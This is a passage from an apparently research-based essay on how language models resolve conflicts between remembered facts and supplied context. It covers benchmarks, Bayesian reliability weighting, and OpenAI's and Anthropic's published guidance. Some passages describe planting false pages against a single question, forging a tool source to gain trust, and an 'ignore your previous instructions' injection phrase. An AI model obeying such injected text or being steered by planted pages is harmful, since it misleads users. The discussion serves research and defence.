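The main objection to this view is that a model can be confident and wrong, especially when the world has changed since its training. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final may be very sure that Argentina is the reigning champion, because the text it learned from was consistent and nothing in its weights indicates that the answer is out of date. A model that trusts such a memory will reject a page that could correct it, and some models have dismissed true reports of recent events in this way.

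ClashEval's results show that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. On the news questions, GPT-4o's closed-book answers had an average token probability of 47%, but only 9% were right. For Llama-3 the figures were 61% and 7%. On Olympic records GPT-4o was underconfident, with an average token probability of 50% and an accuracy of 63%. ClashEval's correction relies on this average, though it isn't strictly the probability that an answer is right. When Pham and Tran repeated the experiment, the correction scored better than plain reading with Qwen3.5 and worse with Llama 3.1.

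Asking a model several times doesn't always solve the problem. Pham and Tran had a model write down what it knew six times, and on one question it named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser every time, when the adviser was Niko Tinbergen. Models also don't reliably decline to answer questions on subjects they know badly. Qwen3.5 answered 94% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law from memory, and got 60% of the full set wrong.

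Telling a model to rely on its memory does little when it has no memory of an event. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of Lai and Huang's planted answers about events after its training cutoff. When they gave o4-mini the knowledge-first instruction for recent events, adoption fell only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points.

### Which facts are safe to hold on to

A defender can answer that a model should resist its context only on stable, well-known facts. It should reject a passage that places Melbourne outside Victoria, but it should accept the name of a new chief executive from a company's website. Models already tend to behave this way. With a false passage and the first of the three instructions, GPT-5.1 gave the passage's false answer on 33.1% of the questions it could answer unaided and on 76.4% of the others.

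Results from Pham and Tran's own system, which also consults the model's memory, partly support this reply. With Qwen3.5 and a false fact in the context, the system beat plain reading by 76 points or more on each of four kinds of question: biography, geography, authorship and organisations. When the context was true, it lost 16.1 points on organisations, which fits the reply because their owners and leaders change. But it also lost 10.1 points on biography, which includes facts such as a person's father, education and doctoral adviser. Those hardly ever change, so much of that loss probably came from memories that were never right. A model can safely hold to a fact only if the fact is stable and the model learned it correctly. Even geographical facts can change, as when Kazakhstan renamed its capital in 2019 and restored the old name in 2022.

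Lai and Huang's knowledge-first instruction did almost no harm, but that doesn't settle the question either. Their older questions are about past events, such as a nomination in 2020, where a true passage seldom contradicts a correct memory. The hard case is a question whose answer has changed, where the model learned the old answer and the page gives the new one. Wallat and colleagues collected changed facts that would test this case.

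There are usable signs of what a model knows well, but the model's own verdict is a weak one. Pham and Tran showed models their own statements one at a time and asked whether each was correct. The models' replies ranked a true statement above a false one only 60 to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier reached 82 to 84% by combining these replies with other clues, such as how many of the six attempts had produced the statement and whether the statement fitted the supplied facts. But the classifier had to learn from statements already marked true or false, mostly by comparison with Wikidata, and it worked much less well on a model it hadn't been trained for.

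## The view that each source should count by its reliability

Some researchers reject both defaults. They argue that a system should estimate how likely each answer is to be right, give the likelier one, and decline to answer if neither is likely enough. The calculation comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, but its inputs are hard to obtain.

### The odds that the context is right

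Suppose the context gives one answer and the model's memory gives another, so at most one of them is right. Call the two possibilities C (the context's answer is right) and M (the remembered answer is right). Let E stand for any evidence about the case, such as the page's date or how consistently the model repeats its answer. Within disagreements, Bayes' theorem gives P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E), and the same formula holds for M. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E):

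P(C | E) / P(M | E) = [P(C) / P(M)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | M)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks at the particular case. These odds describe the track records of the two sources and are different from the model's prior. The second factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the context is right than if memory is right. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

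The prior odds depend on the context reliability rate, π, which is the probability that an answer supplied by the context is right. Suppose memory is right 60% of the time, and the two sources err independently and never give the same wrong answer. The table shows the expected results for 100 questions at three values of π.

| π | Only context right | Only memory right | Both wrong | Context right, given disagreement | Memory right, given disagreement |
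|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 78% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 36 | 24 | 21% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 9% | 55% |

At π = 0.9 the context is right in only 78% of disagreements, because the 54 questions that both sources get right produce no disagreement. At π = 0.4 memory is more than twice as likely as the context to be right. But memory is still wrong more often than it is right, because neither source is right in 24 of the 76 disagreements.

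Evidence about the individual question can change these figures. Suppose π = 0.4 again, and that the model gives the same answer in six separate attempts 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If all six answers agree on this question, the 36 cases where only memory is right are multiplied by 0.8, giving 28.8, and the 16 and 24 cases where memory is wrong are multiplied by 0.4, giving 6.4 and 9.6. The probability that memory is right is now 28.8 out of 44.8, or 64%.

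### When to answer at all

Pham and Tran's scoring gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An answer with probability q of being right therefore scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which is above zero only when q exceeds 50%. A system should give its most probable answer when that answer passes this threshold, and otherwise decline. C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970. In the example, the system should follow the context at π = 0.9, decline at π = 0.4 and follow memory, by a narrow margin, at π = 0.2.

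The figure of one half comes from the scoring. If a wrong answer loses k points, the break-even probability is k / (1 + k). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state the required confidence in their instructions, with a penalty of 1 point for a 50% threshold and 9 points for a 90% threshold. A hospital might want the 90% threshold for drug doses, so even the 78% answer would need a further check. On a test that only counts right answers, a wrong answer loses no points, so any guess that could be right raises the expected score.

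The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) uses the same scoring as Pham and Tran in a test of factual knowledge. On the firm's current leaderboard, *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, meaning it declined 96% of the questions it didn't get right. Some current models can evidently decline to answer when they can't recall a fact.

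### Why no fixed rule is best everywhere

The table compares whole strategies on the worked example. It gives the points each would earn on 100 questions, including those where the sources agree.

| Strategy | π = 0.2 | π = 0.4 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the context's answer | −60 | −20 | 80 |
| Always give the remembered answer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Answer only when the two agree | 12 | 24 | 54 |

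Each strategy's score is a straight line in π. A fixed rule earns one average score, S(1), on true contexts and another, S(0), on false ones, and changing π only changes the proportions of the two:

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

An operator who knows π can choose the best strategy for that value. In the example, the best attainable score stays at 20 until π reaches 1/3, then rises by 6 points for every 0.1 of π, and after π = 5/7 by 20 points for every 0.1. This curve is convex because its slope never falls. Each of the three lines touches it over one stretch and lies below it everywhere else. Pham and Tran prove that the best attainable score is always convex and that no fixed rule can exceed it at any π.

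A fixed rule can still be a good choice. In the example, an operator whose pages are right more than 5/7 of the time loses nothing by always following them. The proof also assumes that settings differ only in π, so that false pages are similar across settings.

An alternative is to favour the context more strongly the more it changes the model's prediction. AdaCAD, an adaptive version of context-aware decoding that Han Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this at each token. It sets the strength of the contrast to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the context, which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69 for predictions with nothing in common.

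But swapping the two predictions doesn't change the divergence. Suppose a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 90% from memory and "London" 10%, and a false page reverses the figures. If the model instead misremembers the capital as London, with 90%, and a true page reverses the figures, the divergence is identical. If divergences are the same for true and false pages across many questions, the evidence factor in Bayes' formula is 1, and the divergence can show that the model's memory and the page conflict but can't help decide which is right.

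### One question with four contexts

Pham and Tran built GRACE to check these predictions. It pairs every question with four versions of the supplied facts, called states. For the question of who wrote *The Double Helix*, they are as follows:

- Clean: the facts name James Watson, the true author.
- Broken: the fact that names the author is missing.
- Wrong branch: a false fact names Vladimir Lenin instead.
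- Competing: the true fact and the false one both appear.

The model's memory stays the same throughout, so only the context can change the score. Pham and Tran tested existing methods on 675 questions in all four states, using Qwen3.5-35B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. No method did well on both clean and wrong-branch contexts.

The next table covers 267 questions that Llama answered correctly with no context, each now paired with a wrong-branch context. The last row is Pham and Tran's own system.

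| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |
| Pham and Tran's system | 32.2% | 51.3% | 16.5% |

The plain reader usually declined to answer when the context contained the false fact. Both kinds of contrastive decoding turned many of those refusals into wrong answers and recovered almost none of the model's prior knowledge. The plain reader's low error rate is largely due to Llama's tendency to decline, since Qwen gave a wrong answer in 72.4% of its equivalent cases. With clean contexts, AdaCAD answered 92.8% of the same 267 questions correctly, against 81.1% for the plain reader.

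Pham and Tran also measured the divergence at the first token of Llama's answers. It averaged 0.335 for wrong-branch contexts and 0.284 for clean ones, so it was a weak sign of a problem. Among wrong-branch contexts, the average was nearly the same whether the model's memory was right (0.345) or wrong (0.343). AdaCAD's score on these contexts fell from −38 in the third with the smallest divergences to −79 in the third with the largest.

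These checks support the theory, but the downward trend disappears when the divergence is averaged over all the tokens of an answer. The 0.345 and the 0.343 also both come from false contexts. A more direct test would compare the two cases a decoder most needs to tell apart: a false context that conflicts with a right memory, and a true context that conflicts with a wrong one.

### Adding the missing inputs

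Pham and Tran's own system estimates how reliable the model's memory is on each question and lets the operator state π. It works in four steps.

1. The model reads the question and the supplied facts, then writes notes on what it knows. Each note is a short statement that confirms a supplied fact, contradicts it, adds something or links the question to an answer. The model does this six times.
2. The small classifier described earlier estimates the probability that each note is true, and the software turns this into "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". It deliberately overstates notes that bear on the answer and understates the others. A note with a 50% chance of being true counts as 67% if it could settle the question and 20% if it is peripheral.
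3. The model reads everything and reports the context's answer, the remembered answer, how the two relate and its own conclusion.
4. A second classifier, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The software adjusts that probability for π and gives the best candidate if it exceeds one half.

The selector learned from data in which one context in four was true, so its estimates assume π = 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. For another π, the software multiplies the odds of each answer that came from the context by the ratio of the new odds to the old. At π = 0.9 the new odds are 9 to 1, so the ratio is 27. A context answer that the selector rated at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) then rises to 87% (27 to 4). At π = 0.1 the same answer falls to 8%. The software doesn't adjust the probabilities of remembered answers. When memory and context conflict, those probabilities should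 fall as π rises, so the software slightly overrates remembered answers when π is high.

With Qwen, the system scored 45.3 over the four GRACE states, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama, it scored 35.0, compared with 27.5. Pham and Tran also varied the mix of clean and wrong-branch contexts and compared their system with the best existing method for each mix. The system's lead with Qwen was 25.7 points when 10% of the contexts were clean, 21.3 at 50%, 11.4 at 75% and 1.5 at 99%. Its leads with Llama were smaller, and above 50% they were within the range of chance.

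In these mixtures the system had access to the true share of correct contexts, which an operator rarely knows. But most of the gain came from the notes. Qwen's overall score fell by 21.7 points without them, by 9.7 without the selector, and by 7.1 when the model stated every note confidently.

The gains shrank or vanished outside GRACE. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents were false, the system tied with Astute RAG when both used Qwen. With Llama it scored −29.1, well below GenRead, which scored −9.5 and declined to answer 62% of the questions. The selector, which was trained on lists of facts, gave answers from these prose documents an average probability of 49%, but only 18% of them were right. On the housing-law questions that Qwen mostly gets wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0 and the plain reader scored 11.4. Raising π to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8, as would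 be expected from the theory, but it never beat the plain reader.

A learned estimate of reliability can transfer badly, as an earlier version of the selector shows. On Mintaka, a set of questions that often involve comparing or counting, the model's own conclusions scored 44.2, and the selector lowered the score to 26.4. It had learned to favor names that appeared in the notes, and for a question about an author who had piloted steamboats, it chose "Mississippi River".

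### Setting trust by the model's own confidence

A simpler version of the view uses only the model's confidence. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal situated faithfulness. A model should answer correctly whether its context is true or false, relying on its own knowledge when that is sound and on the context when it isn't. They paired every question in six datasets with one true and one false context. In one dataset, the false contexts are real Reddit posts containing factual mistakes. They score a model by averaging its accuracy with true contexts and its accuracy with false ones.

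By this measure, GPT-4o scored 53.9% when it simply read the context and 70.8% when it had no context. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. In the rule-based kind, the software keeps the model's remembered answer if the model's confidence in it passes a cut-off, and otherwise uses the answer from the context. This raised GPT-4o's score to 74.3%. In the self-guided kind, the prompt includes a warning that the context may be wrong, and the model weighs the two answers itself. This improved on simple reading by 24.2 points.

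Llama-3-8B scored 58.7% with the rule and 53.5% when it reasoned aloud. When asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, it correctly recalled that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted a false document that named Philadelphia, reasoning that it had no information about him being mayor elsewhere. Huang and colleagues raised its reasoning score to 62.4% through training. They collected one argument from the model after telling it correctly which source was right and another after telling it incorrectly, then trained it to prefer the first.

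This score weights true and false contexts equally, which amounts to assuming π = 0.5. In the Bayesian example, if the errors are independent, the remembered answer is more likely to be right than the context's whenever m, the model's probability of being right on that question, is greater than π. The cut-off should therefore equal π. A cut-off of 50% suits data in which half the contexts are false, but an operator whose pages are right 95% of the time should keep a remembered answer only when the model is more than 95% sure of it.

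Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found direct evidence that the same source deserves different trust on different questions. They gave models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer close to the right one. On problems that the models almost never solved unaided, the wrong answer raised the share of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that they usually solved, it cut the share from 76.3% to 22.4%. Always consulting a source can still be good enough. For a source that is right 80% of the time, doing so lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only when it would help.

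### Operators rarely know π

Pham and Tran suggest setting π to 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and 0.9 or more for curated ones. They leave estimating π from a system's ordinary traffic to future work. Taken literally, 0.5 means that half of the context's answers are wrong, which is an odd value for a mostly reliable source.

A poor guess may do little harm. On GRACE, Qwen with π left at 0.25 scored 64.3 on clean contexts and 17.9 on wrong-branch ones, while the plain reader scored 70.5 and −63.9. At these scores, the plain reader does better overall only when more than about 93% of contexts are true. Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA, a set of fairly easy questions, imply a break-even point of about 94% for self-guided reasoning. But on ClashEval with Llama, Pham and Tran's system beat the plain reader only when fewer than about 40% of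 the documents were true.

An operator could estimate π by checking a sample of answers by hand, but a single average hides large differences between questions. A search engine's pages may be right nearly every time about capital cities and almost never about questions such as how many rocks to eat. Errors are also hard to screen out. When every ClashEval document was true, Pham and Tran's selector could answer 93% of the questions while keeping the share of wrong answers to 5%. When one document in ten was altered, it could answer only 16%.

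An adversary can exploit the average by planting false pages for a single question, which barely changes π for the whole system but brings it close to zero for that question. Pham and Tran acknowledge that their method does not defend against a targeted attack.

Judging each page by its apparent source is unreliable, because whoever writes the page can also misstate its source. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, all nine models tested on arithmetic accepted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user. A user could gain some of the same trust by writing "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is". Kawada and Kellis recommend that tools attach a cryptographic tag to their output, which software outside the model can check and an attacker can't forge.

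### Confidence that the model doesn't use

Even an accurate confidence estimate may not separate right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to keep.

Other work suggests that models often have useful confidence but don't act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' stated confidence stayed about as informative as before, so a drop in its quality doesn't explain why they failed to decline when they should have. The GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash were well calibrated on the easier tests. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B became more likely to decline than to answer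 only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Under a scoring rule with equal rewards and penalties, it would lose points on average when it answered with confidence between 39% and 50%.

Kawada and Kellis measured the same weakness when models receive outside evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, a model's initial odds should count at full strength in the final odds, which corresponds to a weight of 1. The nine models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.5, a model that initially gives its own answer odds of 4 to 1 behaves as if those odds were only 2 to 1 before considering the evidence. In logic puzzles, models adopted a proposed solution between 93% and 100% of the time when it was presented as evidence, even though they had correctly rejected it when asked to check it.

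These findings favour leaving the final comparison to ordinary software, as Pham and Tran and Huang's rule-based methods do. The software can apply a threshold exactly, but it can't correct a bad estimate.

### Errors that both sources share

The worked example assumed that memory and context err independently and never make the same mistake, so any answer they agreed on had to be right. In practice, they can share a source. A model may have learned a popular myth from the same websites that the retriever searches, or from copies of them.

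With π = 0.4 and memory right 60% of the time, as before, the two sources would agree on 48 questions out of 100 if they gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong. Of those 48 answers, 24 would be false, so a system that treated agreement as confirmation would be wrong on half of them. Methods for resolving knowledge conflicts would not be triggered, because the sources agree.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. Asking the same model again may not expose them, as with Dawkins's adviser, and asking a second model does not fully solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found that different models tended to miss the same items in the same direction. Their errors had correlations of about 0.40 to 0.69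 after allowing for the size of the quantity. Learning from similar text would explain the shared errors, but so would misleading questions.

Pages written by AI probably add to the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A page written by a similar model may therefore contain the same mistake that the model retrieving it would make.

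Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's answers to find its most common wrong answer to a problem, then gave the model either that answer or another wrong answer of similar size. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time and the other answer 6.4% of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their own wrong answers 99% of the time and the others about two-thirds of the time.

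This behaviour is partly justified by Bayes' theorem, since an answer that already seemed probable should seem more so when a second source supports it. The mistake is to count the page and the model's memory as two sources when both derive from the same text. In that case the page's agreement adds nothing, and its evidence factor in Bayes' theorem is 1. To apply this correction, an operator would need to know which pages share an origin with the model's training data, and few developers publish that data.

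## The view that the task decides, and that the model should say when sources disagree

A model needs to know the task, as well as which source is right, to decide what to answer. Suppose an employee in Britain shows a model a contract that grants no paid holiday, although British law entitles almost every worker to 5.6 weeks a year. Neither source is mistaken, so the right reply depends on whether the employee asked what the contract says or what the law requires.

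| Question | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How much paid holiday does this contract give me? | None | The context |
| What is the legal minimum? | 5.6 weeks | Memory, or a search |
| Is the holiday clause valid? | No, it falls below the legal minimum | Both |
| How much paid holiday do I get? | The contract gives none, but the law entitles you to 5.6 weeks | Both, each with its origin |

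In the last row, the employee hasn't said which source should take priority. Supporters of this view want the model to give both answers there and state where each comes from. Either answer alone would hide the disagreement, which is probably what the employee most needs to know.

A few words, such as "in this story" or "is it true that", can change whether a model should answer from the context or from its prior knowledge. Similarly, when a question comes with a picture of a chicken, the answer depends on the picture if the question is about "this" chicken, but not if it is about "most" chickens.

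Someone who prefers to weigh sources by reliability can accept much of this, because reliability depends on the question. The contract is certain to be right about what it grants, so π is 1 for that question, whatever the law provides. But this reply works only once somebody has settled which question the employee was asking.

### One set of facts, five tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze kept the facts fixed and changed the task. They looked for questions where a model gave the same answer under every wording they tried and also rejected the alternative. They paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answers that a boulder from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage attributes them to Mars's gravity and the absurd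 one to a dance party.

| Task | What the model reads | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out a sentence | One passage | A sentence in the passage that answers the question |
| Answer from the passage only | One passage | The passage's answer |
| Answer from memory only | One passage, as a distraction | The model's own answer |
| Combine memory and passage | One contradicting passage | Both answers |
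| Answer from search results, with no preferred source | Two passages that contradict each other | Both answers |

Contradictions made little difference to copying but lowered scores substantially on the other tasks. On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored 89.2% when the passage matched its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. It often used the passage despite being told to ignore it. On the passage-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its memory, apparently because it used its memory despite being told not to.

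These results are a problem for anyone who wants models to favour either the passage or their memory on every task. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right, models did better on the passage-only task and worse on the memory-only one.

However, the fall to 33.7% measures how badly the model followed an instruction about sources, not how truthful it was. The questions came from datasets in which each question has at least two acceptable answers, so the contradicting passage could well be right, and "correct" on the memory-only task means matching the model's unaided answer. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the order of the three kinds of passage. A 2026 test of task wording on five models was more encouraging, at least for the Gemini model, which mostly ignored its context when asked to answer from its own knowledge.

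Models also confuse tasks when they grade other models. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference answer and a reply, and asked whether the two matched. In one case, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", and the reply repeated the passage. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was to report what the passage said. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 among the humans, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Studies that use a model as grader, such as Lai and Huang's, may therefore undercount answers that follow a false passage.

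### Two answers, each with its origin

To report both answers, a model has to be able to tell them apart. In *DisentQA* (2022), Neeman and colleagues trained a model to give two answers to every question, one labelled as coming from the passage and the other as coming from memory. The training examples included true passages, passages with an altered answer, and empty or unrelated passages, for which the model was trained to say that the passage gave no answer.

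The extra answer didn't weaken the model's recall. With an empty context, the best version got about 31% of Natural Questions right from memory, compared with 27.7% for a model trained only to answer closed-book. But the memory answer changed with the passage, which it shouldn't. It was slightly less accurate when the passage was unrelated and much more accurate when the passage was true. In the training examples with true passages, the two answers always matched, so the model learned to copy the passage's answer as its memory answer.

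That undermines the labels when a reader would rely on them, because two matching answers look like confirmation even though the passage may have produced both. Asking the question closed-book in a separate run avoids the problem but requires running the model twice.

*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) breaks the job into three abilities: detecting that a conflict exists, finding the conflicting information, and giving a distinct answer for each side. Models did well on the first and struggled with the other two. A model that can only detect a conflict could warn the employee that something in the contract looks wrong, but couldn't point to the holiday clause.

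Conflicts are also harder to notice when nobody has hinted at them. The questions in *Who's Who* (2024) each have several right answers because different people or things share a name. Models received a passage for each answer, with no warning that the answers differed. Models that could easily answer from any one passage did much worse when given all of them. They generally did better when there were more conflicting answers, which suggests that a disagreement between just two passages is the easiest to miss.

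Newer models haven't closed the gap. The seven tested in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* still fell short, although measurements of their internal activity showed some awareness of the conflicts. Part of the failure may therefore lie in reporting conflicts that the models have already detected. On the two-passage task in *Task Matters*, which penalises both missing and surplus answers, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 with a plausible contradiction and 66.6 with an absurd one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, scored 60.2 and 67.1. The comparison is loose because each model had its own set of questions, but GPT-5.2's greater general ability clearly didn't make it much better at giving both answers.

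### Authority is not credibility

Developers publish guidance on how their models should treat what they read. To understand it, readers need to distinguish authority, the standing to tell a model what to do, from credibility, how likely a statement is to be true. A user has authority over the task but can be wrong about the capital of Poland. A laboratory report is probably right about a patient's potassium level, even though it has no authority over the model.

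The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, then developers, then users, then default guidelines. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. A model that reads "ignore your previous instructions" on a web page should therefore not follow that instruction.

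This ranking is about which instructions to follow, not which claims to believe. A model that disbelieved everything without authority couldn't use a calculator or a search engine. Even the ban on following instructions from sources without authority has exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the same update allows models to treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The setup instructions in a software project that a user has asked the model to install would be a natural example.

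Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model, Claude. Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", such as operators and users, but treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email asking for a payment, Claude learns only that the sender wants a payment. Claude should judge how far to believe such material by considering its source. It can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

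Authority doesn't always determine what a model believes. Kawada and Kellis's models believed a tool, which has no authority, more readily than a user, who has it. Nor does a user's authority to ask a question make its premise true. If a user asks "Since London is the capital of Poland, which ministries are there?", a model that corrects the premise isn't disobeying. Models often correct a false statement when someone asks about it directly but let it stand in a routine task, such as editing a paragraph that contains it. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI updated the Spec to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

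OpenAI reorganised the Spec again on 29 October, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes truthfulness about what the model knows and is uncertain about. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Using context as evidence about the task in this way is separate from judging whether a document in that context is right about the world.

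Both developers also address what a model should do when it suspects that its surroundings are artificial. Askell and colleagues urge Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. The October Spec has a firmer rule, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects and would extend it to all effects. Under either version, a model may believe it is probably in a test but must still act as if it weren't.

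All of this describes how the developers want their models to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way.

### When nobody has said which source to use

Most requests don't name a source, so the model has to infer from the task which one to use. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to consider the purpose behind it. In one of their examples, a user who asks for a fix to one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. The same approach suits the employment contract example, where the model would answer from the contract and then mention the law.

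OpenAI takes a similar view. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it gives one reason for the October revision: models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec the model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification when needed.

But the model's sense of what people usually want also comes from training, and it can be wrong about a particular person, just as a remembered fact about bananas can be wrong about a particular banana. A novelist who asks a terse question about her own plot may get an answer about real geography. Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new ones, several considerations already settle the answer, so they teach little about hard cases.

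A model can also work out the task and still use the wrong source. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 had explicit instructions and still drew on the wrong source much of the time. This view can be right about what a model should do even though current models do it poorly.

### When two answers are one too many

A model that reported every disagreement would be exhausting to use. In March 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, partly to cut unnecessary caveats, and said the update reflected user feedback. Askell and colleagues also don't want "hedge-everything" help.

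The sensible reply is to report a disagreement only when it is worth the reader's time. Let q be the probability that the asker wanted the answer the model is about to leave out, L the cost to the asker of not getting it, and c the cost of reading one more sentence. The sentence is worth including when

q × L > c

Suppose a sentence giving the other answer takes five seconds to read. If one asker in ten wanted that answer and would lose ten minutes without it, omitting the sentence has an expected loss of 60 seconds, so the model should include it. If only one in a hundred wanted it and would lose a minute, the expected loss is 0.6 seconds, and the model should leave it out. When several weeks' paid holiday is at stake, even a very small chance that the asker wanted the other answer justifies including the sentence.

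Many disagreements between sources need no warning. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* sorts disagreements into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. If one page places an event in Warsaw and another in Poland, they differ only in granularity, and the more precise answer is consistent with both. If one page gives an old price and another a new one, the model only needs to include a date. Readers are most likely to want both sides when sources differ in perspective.

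Giving both sides can also mislead. "One source recommends eating a rock a day, while others advise against it" would accurately report what Google's search found in 2024, but it would be a terrible answer. The model has to add that the first source is a satirical newspaper and that nobody should eat rocks. To do that, it has to judge which sources are reliable, so it can't avoid the problem of the previous view by reporting everything and leaving the reader to choose.

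An agent, meaning a model that carries out actions as well as answering, often can't give two answers. If a coding agent remembers that a function takes two arguments but the documentation in its context lists three, it has to write one or the other. It can often test which is right, in this case by running the function, so it has less need to choose between sources on trust.

If the agent can't test, it may be able to ask, or take a step it can undo. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles telling agents to prefer reversible approaches and to minimise and disclose irreversible actions. Mowshowitz regrets that the October 2026 Spec moved the section on side effects to a level that users can override. If the agent can't test, ask or undo, it has to pick one source by weighing how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. It can still record that the sources disagreed and which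 one it followed, so that a person who later finds an error knows where to look.

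## When text models keep to memory and when they follow the page

The four views disagree about what a model should do when its sources conflict. How much difference each view would make in practice depends on whether models more often keep to memory when the context is right or follow the context when it is wrong. Methods that push models towards the context are worth having if the first mistake is more common, even though they sometimes amplify false text, but they make things worse if the second is more common. Two much-cited studies seem to disagree about which mistake that is.

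### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* that the models they tested relied heavily on memory. They fine-tuned (further trained) versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from passages. To test the models, they replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same type, for example changing "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. They counted only questions that a model got right with the unaltered passage. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the test set. One fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time.

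Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found almost the reverse. They asked eight models each question without any passages, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website. On PopQA, a question set built from Wikidata, when every passage in the context opposed the remembered answer, ChatGPT chose the passages' answer over its own about 96% of the time and GPT-4 did so 91% of the time. Across the eight models, the rate ranged from 84% to 98%.

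The way the passages were written explains part of the gap. When Xie and colleagues tested the same models on passages with swapped names, the models kept to their remembered answers far more often. A swap changes one name but leaves the surrounding facts pointing to the old answer. In one example, the edited text called London the capital of the USA but also mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. Bad grammar isn't the problem, since Longpre and colleagues' human graders found 84% of their same-type replacements fluent.

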